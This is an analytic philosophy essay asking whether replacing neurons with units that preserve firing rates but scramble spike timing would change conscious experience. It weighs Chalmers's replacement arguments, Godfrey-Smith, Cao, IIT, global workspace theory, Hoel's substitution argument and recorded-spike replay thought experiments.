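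Flipping the switch could duplicate or drop spikes, as it could with chips that run slightly late. Suppose a neuron would fire at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 milliseconds, and its rate-matched unit, which has to match the count over 100 milliseconds, fires at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95. If someone switches from exact to scrambled timing at 55 milliseconds, the next neuron receives eight spikes instead of five. If they switch the other way, it receives two. Surgeons could avoid this by switching only at the edge of a 100-millisecond window. Across thousands of independent units, the errors would also mostly cancel.

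A harder problem is that two circuits with different spike timing may not stay in corresponding states. If the switched circuits help the person see a line drawing of a cube, which seems to face one way and then the other, small random differences could tip the two circuits towards opposite views. When the switch was flipped, the person would then say that the cube had just turned round. This is not a case of dancing qualia, because the person notices the change, and Chalmers's principle doesn't cover the two systems at that moment. A plain red apple is a better test because there is only one way to see it.

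The argument also needs the person to stay conscious throughout. Mogensen mentions the hypothesis that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. People would not notice these gaps because they would not be conscious during them. If scrambled timing in one area stopped all of the person's experience, flipping the switch for a second would create such a gap. The person would have no experience of a blue apple to compare with the red one, and would afterwards claim to have seen red all along. Chalmers has to rely on his case against sudden disappearance to rule this out.

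Where the dancing argument does apply, it rules out only differences that the person could notice. The rate-matched circuit might still, for instance, make an experience start a few milliseconds later. So if both arguments are sound and behaviour stays exactly the same, losing spike timing makes at most a slight difference to experience.

### How near is near enough?

At least with well-made units, the most likely result is perhaps a small change in behaviour. Joe might cheer 5 milliseconds late or learn a new piano piece a little more slowly. Strictly speaking, he would not be a functional isomorph, so Chalmers's principle would not apply to him.

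Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, thinks this is true of every replacement. He regards functional similarity as a matter of degree, although philosophers talk as if a brain could have a perfect functional duplicate. His simplest example is timing. Some facts about timing clearly affect how a brain works, such as how long a process takes and whether two processes happen together. Others seem to matter very little, but a brain that differs in them is still doing something different. He calls the question of how closely a perfect duplicate's timing must match the original's "ill-posed", because there is no fact about how many milliseconds a difference must be before it counts.

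Traditional functionalists could overlook this because they usually described the mind as a table of states and transitions, without mentioning how long each transition takes. Godfrey-Smith compares such a description to saying that Microsoft Word runs on two computers even though one is faster. He thinks that if the process behind an experience lasts a millisecond longer, the experience changes too, if only slightly.

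He concludes that the replacement arguments fail. Each new unit would work slightly differently from the neuron it replaced, the differences would accumulate, and experience might change "first a little, then a lot." In the dancing version, an outside observer with good enough instruments could see that flipping the switch had changed something, regardless of what the person noticed.

Godfrey-Smith reports in a note that Chalmers answered at the talk with a passage from his *The Conscious Mind*. Chalmers argues there that brains are noisy, so a brain that repeats an operation may produce any result within a certain band, and a duplicate only has to produce a result within that band. The duplicate's result may differ from what the brain would have produced on a given occasion, but the brain could have produced the same result if the noise had been different. A close approximation is therefore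 as good as the original for the purpose of duplicating a person's cognitive capacities.

Godfrey-Smith replies that the noise is itself one of the fine-grained functional features of living systems. Neurons' own activity also changes them, so they don't respond to the same stimulus the same way twice. Comparing a brain and its duplicate on a single operation therefore misses how these effects build up over time.

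Small differences add up faster when they all go in the same direction than when they vary at random. If 20 neurons in a chain each fire a millisecond late, the last one fires 20 milliseconds late. If each is randomly a millisecond early or late, the typical error at the end is only about 4.5 milliseconds. The same is true over time. Suppose noise moves a person's score on some skill up or down by about 1 point a day. After 100 days, the typical change is about 10 points. If the replacement units also lower the score by half a point a day, no single day looks unusual, but after 100 days the score is down about 50 points, far more than noise would explain.

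Chalmers could apply his band to whole histories and require that Joe's year with the units be one he might well have had without them. Random errors might pass this test, but errors in learning could fail it if they always push the same way. The slice experiments give some reason to expect such a bias, since irregular pairing at three pairs per second strengthened synapses at every gap tested. So Godfrey-Smith's reply is strong against units that bias learning but fairly weak against units that only add a little randomness.

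His conclusion about experience also seems too quick. Suppose the only lasting change in Joe's behaviour is that he cheers 5 milliseconds late. If the uniforms looked pale pink to him while he called them bright red, he would be just as wrong as he would be without the delay. Such a short delay also leaves little room for a hidden belief that he is going blind. The fading argument therefore needs only someone who is conscious, reasons normally and makes nearly the same judgements about his experience, not a perfect duplicate.

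This yields a weaker principle than Chalmers's, that small changes in organization which barely affect a person's judgements change experience only slightly, if at all. Godfrey-Smith is right that nothing guarantees that experience stays exactly the same. But if experience changes a lot, either Joe's judgements also change a lot, which is a case the arguments don't cover, or he is badly wrong about what he experiences.

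### Noise that neurons share

The appeal to noise does not easily apply to rate-matched units, because units can each be no more variable than the neurons they replace and still break up the neurons' joint firing pattern. Suppose two neurons respond to a picture at times that vary between showings with a standard deviation of about 10 milliseconds. Nearly all of this variation is shared, so they fire early or late together, and each adds only about 1 millisecond of independent variation. They then fire within 3 milliseconds of each other about 97% of the time.

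If we replace both with units whose spike times vary independently by the same 10 milliseconds, each unit stays within the band of the neuron it replaced, but the two fire within 3 milliseconds of each other only about 17% of the time. Most of the gaps between their spikes are therefore ones the original brain would almost never have produced.

This doesn't refute Chalmers, because his band applies to the results of a system's operations, not to single neurons. But engineers who relied on his argument would have to either make the units' errors correlate as the neurons' errors did, or show that the neurons' joint timing doesn't affect what the person does.

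Chalmers's point about the brain's changing molecules might also extend to spike timing. Cortical neurons fire after different delays each time the same picture appears, yet the picture looks the same. This is evidence that the delay between a stimulus and a spike doesn't matter much to experience. It is weaker evidence that synchrony doesn't matter, because the neurons may shift together and keep their relative timing.

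### Biological detail

Godfrey-Smith credits Rosa Cao with persuading him that philosophers dismiss biological detail too easily. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that what a brain does tightly limits what it could be made of. Neurons do much more than send spikes. Their signalling is closely tied to their metabolism, and some chemicals that help supply the brain with energy also act as signals. Gases such as nitric oxide spread to nearby cells, and astrocytes help regulate synapses. Parts of a neuron's dendrites can release transmitter locally in response to small spikes that rarely reach the cell body, so even the neuron may be the wrong unit to replace.

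A device that copied only a neuron's firing rate would leave all this out. If Joe then behaved oddly, the cause might be a missing chemical signal rather than scrambled timing. To isolate the effect of timing, the thought experiment has to assume that the units reproduce everything else, which is a very large assumption.

Cao also counts a change in a neuron's own state as part of its output, because it alters how the neuron will respond later. She allows that someone who wants to duplicate a brain over only a few hundred milliseconds may perhaps ignore plasticity, but adds that self-modification may matter even on shorter timescales, as in adaptation. She is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing very specific abilities in other materials, since fewer functional properties matter to them than to a whole mental life. If she is right, we shouldn't expect a unit that passes a flash-detection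 test to work equally well in someone who is raising children and arguing about politics.

As Cao points out, none of this contradicts Chalmers's principle, because the principle doesn't specify which materials can share the brain's organization. Her argument therefore makes it less likely that a rate-matched brain would behave normally, but implies nothing about what such a brain would experience if it did behave normally.

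### Whether the arguments beg the question

Godfrey-Smith quotes the philosopher Ned Block as saying that some ways neurons affect each other, such as the slow spread of transmitters through the surrounding fluid, might be difficult or impossible to simulate in real time in a small space. Even if the chips work and behaviour stays exactly the same, Block thinks it begs the question to infer that experience can't have changed, because the two sides disagree about whether experience can change without a change in behaviour.

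Godfrey-Smith more or less agrees, but considers the point about grain more basic. He thinks the arguments put a lot of pressure on biological views once someone grants that the system works exactly the same way after the replacement, even if people like Block can resist that pressure.

The charge can be more specific for spike timing. Chalmers supports his premise with familiar cases, in which people who are rational and attentive are roughly right about their own experience. But everyone in those cases has both normal firing rates and normal spike timing, so the cases don't show whether normal rates are enough to make people reliable or whether normal timing is also needed. Someone who thinks experience depends on synchrony can accept the familiar cases and say that the units damage experience but leave the processes that produce judgements still working.

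Chalmers could reply that every generalization goes beyond the cases that support it, and that we don't usually refuse to extend one just because a new case differs in some respect. This reply is fair when the difference has no known connection with the subject. But the dispute is about whether spike timing has such a connection, so the charge of begging the question seems partly right. The premise is a reasonable default, and it shifts some of the burden of proof to people who think timing matters. But it can't persuade someone who already has an independent reason to connect experience with timing.

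The dispute also depends on what one counts as function. The blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) discusses Block's more recent suggestion that processes beneath the level of computation may matter. It points out that whatever carries out a functional role also plays a causal role at a lower level, so the disagreement may be about which level matters. Spike timing, for example, is a hardware detail in a description of the brain based on firing rates, but part of the organization in a millisecond-by-millisecond description.

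### Whole modules and lookup tables

If a replacement only has to preserve behaviour, the arguments may lead to the implausible conclusion that a lookup table could have experiences. Surgeons could replace the whole visual cortex, rather than individual neurons, with one device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain. They could then enlarge the device until it replaced everything between the senses and the muscles. The device might calculate nothing and just look up each response in an enormous table. The person's behaviour would be unchanged, so by this standard they would still enjoy the basketball game.

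Pautz and Stoljar's *Introduction* to a collection on Block's work describes two of his examples that challenge coarse descriptions of the mind. In one, a billion people with radios control an artificial body and could be functionally equivalent to a person for an hour or so. The other is Commander Data, an android from *Star Trek*, whom Block treats as only a "superficial" functional isomorph. Data's inner states are connected to one another and to behaviour in the ways we describe in everyday life, but may have little else in common with ours. A rate-matched brain resembles the original far more closely than Data resembles us, since it keeps every connection between neurons. This raises the question of whether the extra similarity matters to the arguments.

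The full table is physically impossible. Suppose a module has 1,000 input fibres, each of which either fires or doesn't in each millisecond. A table that covered just 100 milliseconds of input would need 2 to the power of 100,000 entries, a number with more than 30,000 digits. Even if only the spike count on each fibre mattered, and it ranged from 0 to 10, the number of entries would have more than 1,000 digits. Cao uses such limits to argue that "Blockhead", Block's imaginary machine that looks up its replies, could never really have the right functional organization. Chalmers could give the same answer, since his principle concerns what the laws of nature allow. But this answer doesn't apply to tables for small groups of neurons, or to compact devices that calculate the right outputs in an unfamiliar way.

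Requiring gradual steps doesn't help. Surgeons could first merge two neighbouring chips into one device that gave the combined output of both, then add a third, and so on. Each step would be tiny and would leave behaviour unchanged. Chalmers himself lets surgeons remove the devices between neighbouring chips. He also imagines replacing neurons with homunculi who gradually take over one another's jobs until only one is left, and he accepts that the resulting system would be conscious. But the last homunculus keeps a written record of the state of every part, and the records still affect one another in the original pattern, which merging chips into a table would destroy.

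Chalmers can exclude the table by requiring isomorphs to have corresponding parts. But he can't justify this requirement by behaviour alone, because a description of the whole brain as a single part with an astronomical number of states would also determine behaviour. If he requires more parts, he is choosing the grain partly for some other reason. Someone who thinks timing matters can then ask why that reason supports including individual neurons in the description but not the millisecond timing of their spikes.

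A better objection is that the fading argument requires an intact rational subject. Once the merged device has taken over the circuits for reasoning and judgement, nobody in the story is still thinking in the ordinary way, because the table only retrieves answers. If experience fades along with reasoning, there may be no rational subject left to be wrong about it, so the argument no longer works. It would work only for someone who thought that being rational was just behaving rationally.

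But this doesn't apply to a table that replaces only the visual cortex. The person still reasons with their own neurons, receives the usual signals and says the uniforms are bright red. If intact subjects can't be badly wrong about their experience, the table must have preserved the look of red. Some will accept this because they think the look of red depends on what the rest of the brain does with the signals. Others will find it absurd, especially if they think activity in the visual cortex is itself the experience.

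Anyone who finds it absurd that a lookup table could preserve colour experience has to admit that an intact person can be wrong about an entire sense after a change that leaves its output signals the same. They can't then argue that rate-matched units in the visual cortex preserve colour on the grounds that such an error is impossible. Rate-matched units are much more like the original neurons than a lookup table is, but units that also keep spike timing are more like them still, and the fading argument has no rule for how much similarity is enough.

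### An argument that spike patterns are enough

A more direct argument starts from the fact that people can say what they feel, which means experience must be able to influence behaviour. Everything in the brain that influences behaviour does so by affecting which neurons spike and when. Many different arrangements of supporting cells, chemicals and electric fields could produce the same spikes, and if experience depended on which arrangement was responsible, nobody could report the difference. The full pattern of spike times must therefore be sufficient for any experience that a person can report.

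The claim about spikes is most secure for the motor neurons that drive the muscles, since people can't speak or move on purpose without them. But the same reasoning goes too far. Many different brain states could produce the same spikes in the motor neurons, and nobody could report which one did, so the reasoning implies that those spikes are sufficient for experience. A machine driving the nerves of a body without a brain would then give that body a mental life.

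A defender could reply that reportable experience includes what the person would say if asked other questions, which the motor neurons don't determine. That seems right, but the spikes in the rest of the brain don't fully determine it either. For example, someone may know their grandmother's name without thinking of it. The strengths of their synapses help determine what they would say if asked, and many different strengths are compatible with the same second of spiking.

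Experience might affect speech only through spikes without consisting of spikes, so a copy of those spikes could occur without the experience. Similarly, a fire sets off an alarm by sending a signal along a wire, but someone can send the same signal by pressing the test button when there is no fire.

Even if the argument worked, it would show only that exact spike timing is enough for reportable experience, not that it is necessary. Spike times determine the firing rate over any window, so if rates were enough for experience, spike times would be too. The conclusion could therefore be true whether or not a rate-matched brain is conscious.

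The reasoning could count against the importance of timing. If many spike patterns with the same rates would lead to the same reports, nobody could report which pattern had occurred. Rates would then be sufficient for reportable experience, for the same reason that spikes were supposed to be. Like Chalmers's criterion, the argument supports the coarsest description that still determines behaviour.

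### From behaviour to experience

Experimenters can look for that description by scrambling spike times by 5 milliseconds, then 10, then 25, in one area after another, and seeing when people begin to act or speak differently. They might find that firing rates measured over 20 milliseconds are enough in the visual cortex but that parts of the touch cortex need millisecond timing. Engineers could then build units that preserve every disposition, as far as anyone can test.

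Those results support a conclusion about experience only if a conscious, rational person's judgements about their experience match the experience itself. No further scrambling experiment can test this premise, because the test would need units that leave every report unchanged, so no report would reveal a mismatch. Critics of some theories of consciousness use similar substitutions, which change a system's internal workings but not its outputs, and they also need a reason to trust the outputs as evidence about experience.

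Suppose someone is 80% confident that a certain window determines behaviour, and 70% confident that intact people can't be badly wrong about their experience. If the two questions are independent, the arguments support 56% confidence that units with this window would leave experience nearly unchanged. Perfect experiments could raise the 80% to 100%, but that would raise the total only to 70%. Going higher would require a better reason to trust Joe's judgement, or independent evidence about which physical processes experience depends on.

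## What theories of consciousness predict for a rate-matched brain

Suppose surgeons have replaced the neurons throughout Joe's brain with rate-matched units, and he acts, learns and talks exactly as before. Theories of consciousness specify which processes give rise to experience, so we could use a good one to determine whether his experience has changed without relying on what he says.

On some theories, spike timing matters only because it affects what the brain does. If scrambled spikes stopped information about the uniforms from reaching the circuits that control speech and memory, Joe might stop seeing the uniforms, but engineers could restore the experience by getting the information there another way. On other theories, timing matters in itself, even if the brain can do the same things without it, because experience consists partly of activity with the right timing, as a waltz consists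 partly of its rhythm. Since Joe behaves normally, his experience has probably changed only if timing matters in itself.

### Global workspace theory

According to global workspace theory, people are conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that many systems can use it. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, class this as a functionalist theory, meaning that any physical process that broadcasts in the right way is enough for consciousness. If Joe can still describe, remember and respond to the bright uniforms, information about them must be reaching the systems that do these things, so the theory implies that he sees them.

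This verdict could change depending on the role synchrony plays in a broadcast. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) says that a broadcast begins when activity passes a threshold and "ignites", which leads to widespread synchrony, particularly in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. If synchrony is only a means of broadcasting, Joe has lost nothing, because his brain now broadcasts by another means. But if synchrony is part of what makes a broadcast conscious, independent units would remove that part. The theory's central claim is about access to information, so it seems more natural to treat synchrony as a means.

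The philosopher Daniel Dennett, quoted in Hoel (2026), *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, said that global accessibility is consciousness, not a cause of it. Joe's information is as accessible as before, so Dennett's version implies that he is still just as conscious.

Recurrent processing theory, which ties consciousness to feedback between areas of the cortex, probably makes the same prediction. As Gidon and colleagues describe it, feedback is essentially some neurons making others fire. Joe's units keep all the connections and still do this, and the description doesn't specify how precise the timing must be.

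### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) ties consciousness to the power that a system's parts have over one another. Its measure, φ_s, is roughly how much the system as a whole affects itself beyond what its parts would do separately. The calculation starts with the probability of moving from each possible state of the system to every possible next state. Two brains could therefore produce the same spikes over some period and still differ in φ_s if they would have responded differently to other inputs.

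Unlike most theories, IIT has a rule for choosing the time step. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* allows steps of minutes, seconds, milliseconds or less, and selects whichever grain gives the greatest φ_s. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, set out how to build coarse units from fine ones. A coarse unit J has four components:

J = (U_J, τ_J, g_J, W_J)

U_J is the set of smallest parts that make up the unit, and τ_J is the number of smallest time steps it spans. The rule g_J converts everything those parts do during that time into one of two states, such as "on" and "off". W_J is the part of the surrounding system that helps carry the unit's effects.

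Suppose the smallest step is a millisecond, in which a neuron either fires or doesn't. A neuron then has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible spike trains over 20 milliseconds. If the rule counts the neuron as "on" whenever it fires at least twice, spikes at 3 and 8 milliseconds give the same state as spikes at 11 and 19. A rate-matched unit could swap one train for the other without changing anything at this grain. But another rule could require two spikes within 5 milliseconds of each other, in which case replacing the first train with the second would turn the unit off.

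The limit of two states complicates the idea that firing rates are enough, because a rate with many possible values can't be the state of a single unit. Under the simpler rule, for example, two spikes and five spikes give the same state. Marshall and colleagues impose the limit because, with more states, a coarse unit could be credited with causal power that belongs to its finer parts.

Coarse units can have more causal power than fine ones if the fine ones are unreliable. For example, a Poisson unit might fire 50 times per second when its inputs are active and twice per second when they aren't. In any millisecond it will probably be silent in both cases, since the chance of a spike is about 5% with active inputs and 0.2% without. Over 100 milliseconds, it will fire at least twice about 96% of the time if its inputs are active and less than 2% of the time if they aren't. The longer step therefore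 gives a much closer link between cause and effect.

If the winning grain in Joe's original brain was a few milliseconds, Poisson units could therefore make it longer. According to IIT, his experience would then depend on different units, and its amount and character could both change while he went on saying the same things. If it was already 100 milliseconds, his experience might change very little. But a longer grain doesn't always win. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) applies an updated version of the measure to coarse and fine descriptions of a small network and finds that either can score higher, depending on how deterministic the network is.

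Random spikes can also change integrated information erratically. Danilczuk, Pokropski and Suffczynski (2026), in *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network*, used an earlier version of the theory to analyse three simulated neurons. They sent random spikes into one of them, on average once every three time steps. Integrated information fell in some conditions and rose in others, by as much as 420%, with no clear pattern. When they treated the source of the spikes as a fourth part of the network, the whole network's integrated information was always zero, because nothing in the network affected that source. They added spikes to a neuron instead of replacing it with a rate-matched unit, so the numbers don't apply to Joe, but the direction of any change in his brain would be equally hard to predict.

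The internal structure of Joe's units also matters in IIT. Under the rules that Marshall and colleagues propose, a group of parts counts as a coarse unit only if its φ_s is greater than that of any smaller group within it. A chip whose signals ran only one way, from input to output, would have a φ_s of zero and fail this test. IIT might therefore imply that Joe's experience would not survive replacement with such chips, even if they reproduced spike timing exactly.

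IIT implies that there is a definite answer about Joe's consciousness, but nobody can calculate it. Danilczuk and colleagues point out that if each of their three neurons had 100 possible voltage levels, the network would have a million states, which is already too many for the calculation.

Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi's dynamic core hypothesis, a forerunner of IIT, links consciousness to a changing group of neurons that interact much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain over a few hundred milliseconds. The group has that long to form, but this window doesn't set how precisely its neurons must time their spikes. Joe still has a dynamic core if spike counts capture the interactions, but he may not if the interactions depend on precise coincidences between spikes. The hypothesis therefore makes no clear prediction about Joe until someone specifies how to measure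 the interactions.

### Brain rhythms and electromagnetic fields

Godfrey-Smith thinks that experience depends on the combination of signalling between cells across synapses, which Joe's units preserve, and large-scale electrical activity, such as the rhythms that scalp electrodes detect. These rhythms depend partly on ion flows too weak to trigger a spike.

Independent units would largely flatten the rhythms. When 10,000 cells contribute to a rhythm in step, the total is 10,000 times one cell's contribution, but if their timing is random, the contributions mostly cancel and the total is typically only about 100 times. A chip that sent spikes but produced none of the weaker currents would reduce the rhythms even more, however exact its timing. On Godfrey-Smith's view, Joe's experience has therefore probably changed or diminished. He expects consciousness to come in degrees, so Joe need not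 have lost it altogether.

Part of his evidence comes from fruit flies. A rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second in the fly's brain seems to accompany attention and weakens in a sleep-like state. In one experiment, researchers showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger one. When the researchers paired the smaller object with light that activated a reward circuit, the flies attended to that object more often, and the rhythm synchronized with its flicker.

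This shows that the rhythm is related to attention, but by assumption Joe can still pay attention, so Godfrey-Smith needs a different argument to conclude that Joe has lost something. At any moment, what someone sees, how their body feels and their mood all contribute to a single overall experience. Godfrey-Smith thinks this fits a large-scale pattern of activity that many influences can alter at once. The resemblance is suggestive, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiments, and Joe's network of units also combines all these influences.

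Ned Block has also objected that modern lighting constantly exposes people to flicker at various frequencies, which one might expect to disturb the brain's rhythms. If those rhythms matter so much to experience, the effects should be more obvious. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and doesn't answer it.

Electromagnetic field theories associate consciousness with the field that the brain's electrical activity produces. According to Gidon and colleagues, these theories imply that someone's experience will stay the same as long as the field does. Joe's field is different because the currents that produce it flow at different times, so his experience should change if the field's fine timing matters. If only changes over tens of milliseconds matter, units with a short window might preserve his experience, provided they also reproduced the currents.

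### Whether the parts of an experience must coincide

When Joe watches a red uniform move to the left, different neurons respond to its colour and its movement. Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, asks whether such responses have to occur together to form one experience. He distinguishes two answers:

- WeakSync: for every part of the experience, there is a time in the window when that part is present.
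- StrongSync: there is a time in the window when every part is present.

If the response to colour ends before the response to movement begins, the brain satisfies WeakSync but not StrongSync. Bennett proves that the parts can all occur within a window without the combination ever occurring.

Suppose an experience has three parts, each a single one-millisecond spike in a 100-millisecond window. If the three neurons fire in the same millisecond, both WeakSync and StrongSync hold. If we replace them with independent units that each fire once at a random time in the window, WeakSync always holds. But all three spikes land in the same millisecond in only about 1 window in 10,000, so under StrongSync Joe would almost never have the combined experience.

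StrongSync has no definite implication for Joe until someone specifies what counts as a part and how long each part lasts. If each part is a raised firing rate that lasts as long as the uniform is in view, the three parts overlap in Joe's brain just as they did before. Some such choice is needed even for a normal brain, because its spikes don't coincide perfectly either, and a theory that required them to would imply that nobody has experiences.

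Bennett favours StrongSync. He cites evidence that consciousness depends on synchrony and on how strongly brain areas influence one another, and that both often break down when people lose consciousness. But people who lose consciousness also stop responding, so synchrony may matter only because the brain needs it to function, and Joe's brain is assumed to function without it.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as critical: behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the organism, or the organism together with its environment. This helps to show where theories disagree, but, like Chalmers's "neural level", these levels don't specify a time step. Two people could therefore agree that consciousness is a matter of computation and still disagree about whether Joe's consciousness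 has changed, because one describes his brain by spike counts and the other by exact spike times.

### Why Joe's judgement can't settle the matter

Chalmers's arguments can't refute a theory on which timing matters in itself, because anyone who holds such a theory already accepts that experience can change without any change in judgement. But accepting this weakens the evidence for these theories, since much of it comes from reports and other behaviour. In the experiment on cats with a different picture in each eye, for instance, researchers used eye movements to infer which picture a cat saw. If experience and behaviour can vary independently, the extra synchrony they found might have been linked to the eye movements and not to what the cat experienced.

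A defender of timing-based theories could say, without contradiction, that behaviour is a good guide to experience in normal brains and becomes unreliable only when someone changes the spike timing. But in normal brains, experience and behaviour usually change together, so evidence from those brains can link timing with experience but can't easily show that timing would still matter if behaviour stayed the same.

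The theories also make it harder to explain why consciousness evolved. In *Causal-Pattern Theories of Consciousness*, Barnden raises this problem for any theory that says consciousness requires a particular pattern of causes within the brain, including IIT and global workspace theory. What happens next depends directly on the brain's current state, not on the pattern of causes that produced it. If an unconscious process could have produced the same state, natural selection would not have favored the conscious one.

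Joe illustrates the problem, since his brain produces the same behaviour with different timing. But evolution had to work with neurons, not rate-matched units. Precise timing may have been the easiest way for neurons to do a useful job, and experience could have come with it. Barnden presents the problem as a challenge, not a refutation. His solution is that a causal relation can itself be a cause.

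### Theories that reports cannot test

Hoel describes a similar difficulty with testing theories such as IIT, based on the unfolding argument of Doerig and colleagues. They argue that for any network with feedback loops, one can build a network without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. For example, a neuron with a connection back to itself might store whether a light had flashed in the past three steps. A network without loops could do the same by passing the signal along lines with delays of one, two and three steps. IIT can assign consciousness to the network with loops but must assign none to the one without, and their behavior, including anything they report, cannot show whether IIT is right.

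Johannes Kleiner and Hoel made the argument more general. In their account, testing a theory means comparing two functions:

pred: O → E and inf: O → E

Kleiner and Hoel compare the experience a theory predicts from observations of a system's inner workings with the experience an experimenter infers from reports or other behaviour. In their substitution argument, they swap one system for another with the same inputs and outputs. If nearly all the predictions change while the inferences stay the same, they count the theory as false before anyone runs an experiment. But if the predictions can never differ from the inferences, as in the theory that being conscious just means acting conscious, they call the theory trivial because no experiment could count against it.

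Joe's operation is a substitution of this sort. A theory that treats timing as important in itself might predict that the game now looks pale to him, while we would infer from his reports that it looks as bright as ever. By Kleiner and Hoel's standard, the theory fails if nearly all its predictions conflict with such inferences. Hoel also treats the exact timing of reports as irrelevant, so the argument would still apply if Joe spoke 5 milliseconds late.

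Hoel argues that functionalist theories face the same dilemma, though they seemed safer because they concern what a system does. Any function f that a computer can calculate has a shortest program, K(f), that calculates it. Suppose a theory of consciousness concerns a longer program, N, that calculates the same function.

1. If the theory gives different verdicts on N and K(f), the two programs still produce the same outputs, so the theory fails the substitution test.
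2. If it always gives the same verdict on both, that verdict depends only on f, because K(f) does. The details of N are irrelevant, and the theory is trivial.

On this reasoning, someone could replace a global workspace with a shorter program or a lookup table that gave the same reports. The workspace theorist would then have to accept either that the theory's predictions don't match the reports or that the theory is about behaviour alone.

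The theorem ignores computing time, which matters a great deal to a brain. The function f specifies only which output goes with which input. The shortest program might need a century to answer a question that Joe answers in a second. If a theory's tests included response times, many of these programs would no longer count as substitutes, but Joe's units would still count because they work at normal speed.

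Hoel tries to avoid this problem by tying consciousness to continual learning. A fixed network can't substitute for a brain that changes with every experience, because an experimenter could present something new and check whether later responses changed. Such a theory would also avoid triviality, since the brain can learn things that don't yet show in behaviour. But Joe's units aren't fixed, and if they let him learn as he did before, tests of learning won't distinguish him from his former self. Hoel acknowledges that his argument excludes only fixed substitutes.

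Another reply is to trust reports from ordinary humans but not from substitutes. This suits IIT, which starts from the nature of human experience. Hoel objects that this reply protects theories artificially and that nobody has explained where an experiment ends and a substitution begins. The objection is especially strong for gradual replacement. A person with one rate-matched unit can surely still report their own experience reliably, and there is no obvious point in the series at which their reports would become unreliable.

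The strongest conclusion, that these theories are false, also assumes that the substitute's reports are correct. Someone who thinks timing matters in itself says that Joe's reports are wrong, so their theory implies a mismatch, and finding one doesn't count against it. The formal arguments do establish that Joe's reports can't provide evidence for such a theory, which makes it hard to test but doesn't show that it is false.

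### Replaying recorded spikes

Rate-matched units keep the causal links between neurons and change the timing. In a thought experiment from 2022, Gidon and colleagues do the opposite. They imagine recording every spike in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. They then play the recording back into the same neurons in three steps:

1. Electrodes force each neuron to follow its own recording and override any influence from other neurons. She presses the button again, because the recording also drives her motor neurons.
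2. Light blocks the synapses in her brain. The neurons can no longer affect one another, but they fire exactly as before.
3. Surgeons cut out her visual cortex and move it away from the rest of her brain, while the recording continues to play in both.

If spikes alone are enough for experience, she should see green throughout. She should still see it if surgeons kept cutting until every neuron was in a different place, which means scattered neurons could have a conscious experience. Anyone who finds that absurd has to explain at which step she stopped seeing green, and why.

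Theories of consciousness divide differently over the replay than over Joe's operation. Gidon and colleagues made the judgments about what global workspace theory, IIT and field theories imply for the replay.

| Theory | Joe, with rate-matched units | The woman, at step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory | Conscious, unless synchrony is part of broadcasting | Nothing in the theory rules out that she is conscious |
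| IIT | Depends on the winning grain and the design of the units | Not conscious |
| Dynamic core | Depends on how one measures interactions | Probably not conscious, since her neurons don't interact |
| Godfrey-Smith's view | Experience probably changed or diminished | Unclear, since the rhythms may remain but the interactions don't |
| Field theories | Experience changed, if the field's fine timing matters | Conscious, if the field is the same |

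Her button press is not evidence of what she experienced, because the recording would have made her press it regardless. Joe's reports come from judgements he makes at the time. The fading argument therefore applies only to him, and someone could consistently hold that he is conscious and she isn't.

Gidon and colleagues point out that replay would work for other organs. If electrodes made every cell in a heart repeat its recorded activity, the heart would still pump blood, even though its cells no longer affected one another. They ask why the brain should be different. A functionalist could answer that pumping is something the heart does to blood, whereas thinking depends on how the brain's own states affect one another.

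In the 2025 paper, Gidon and colleagues simulated the replay on a computer, using a model visual cortex of five neurons with two inputs. Green light activated both inputs and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light made only one fire. They recorded the neurons' voltages under green light and then used a simulated voltage clamp, a device that monitors a neuron and injects current only if its voltage strays from the recording. With the clamp on, all five neurons fired even when the light was red.

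The network was then shown green light with the clamp still on. Its neurons matched the recording on their own, so the clamp injected no current. Every spike occurred when it should, and each neuron affected the others normally. But the clamp would have prevented the network from responding differently to red or blue light. On a functionalist theory, this changed the network's organization, which includes how it would respond to other inputs. IIT also implies a large change, for much the same reason. On either theory, if the network were conscious, switching on the clamp could therefore alter or remove its experience even though the clamp injected no current.

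Gidon and colleagues regard this as a paradox for the idea that computation gives rise to consciousness, but it is not a contradiction. Locking a door changes whether people can leave the room, even if nobody tries to, and a functionalist can say that consciousness also depends on what could have happened. It is harder to believe, though, that someone's headache could depend on what their brain would have done if the light had been red.

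A theory could avoid this result by tying experience to the spikes that actually occur and the effects neurons actually have on one another. The idle clamp changes neither, so the network's experience would be the same with or without it. The theory also wouldn't count scattered neurons as conscious, since they have no effect on one another. But to imply anything about Joe, it would still need to specify how precisely the spikes must be timed.
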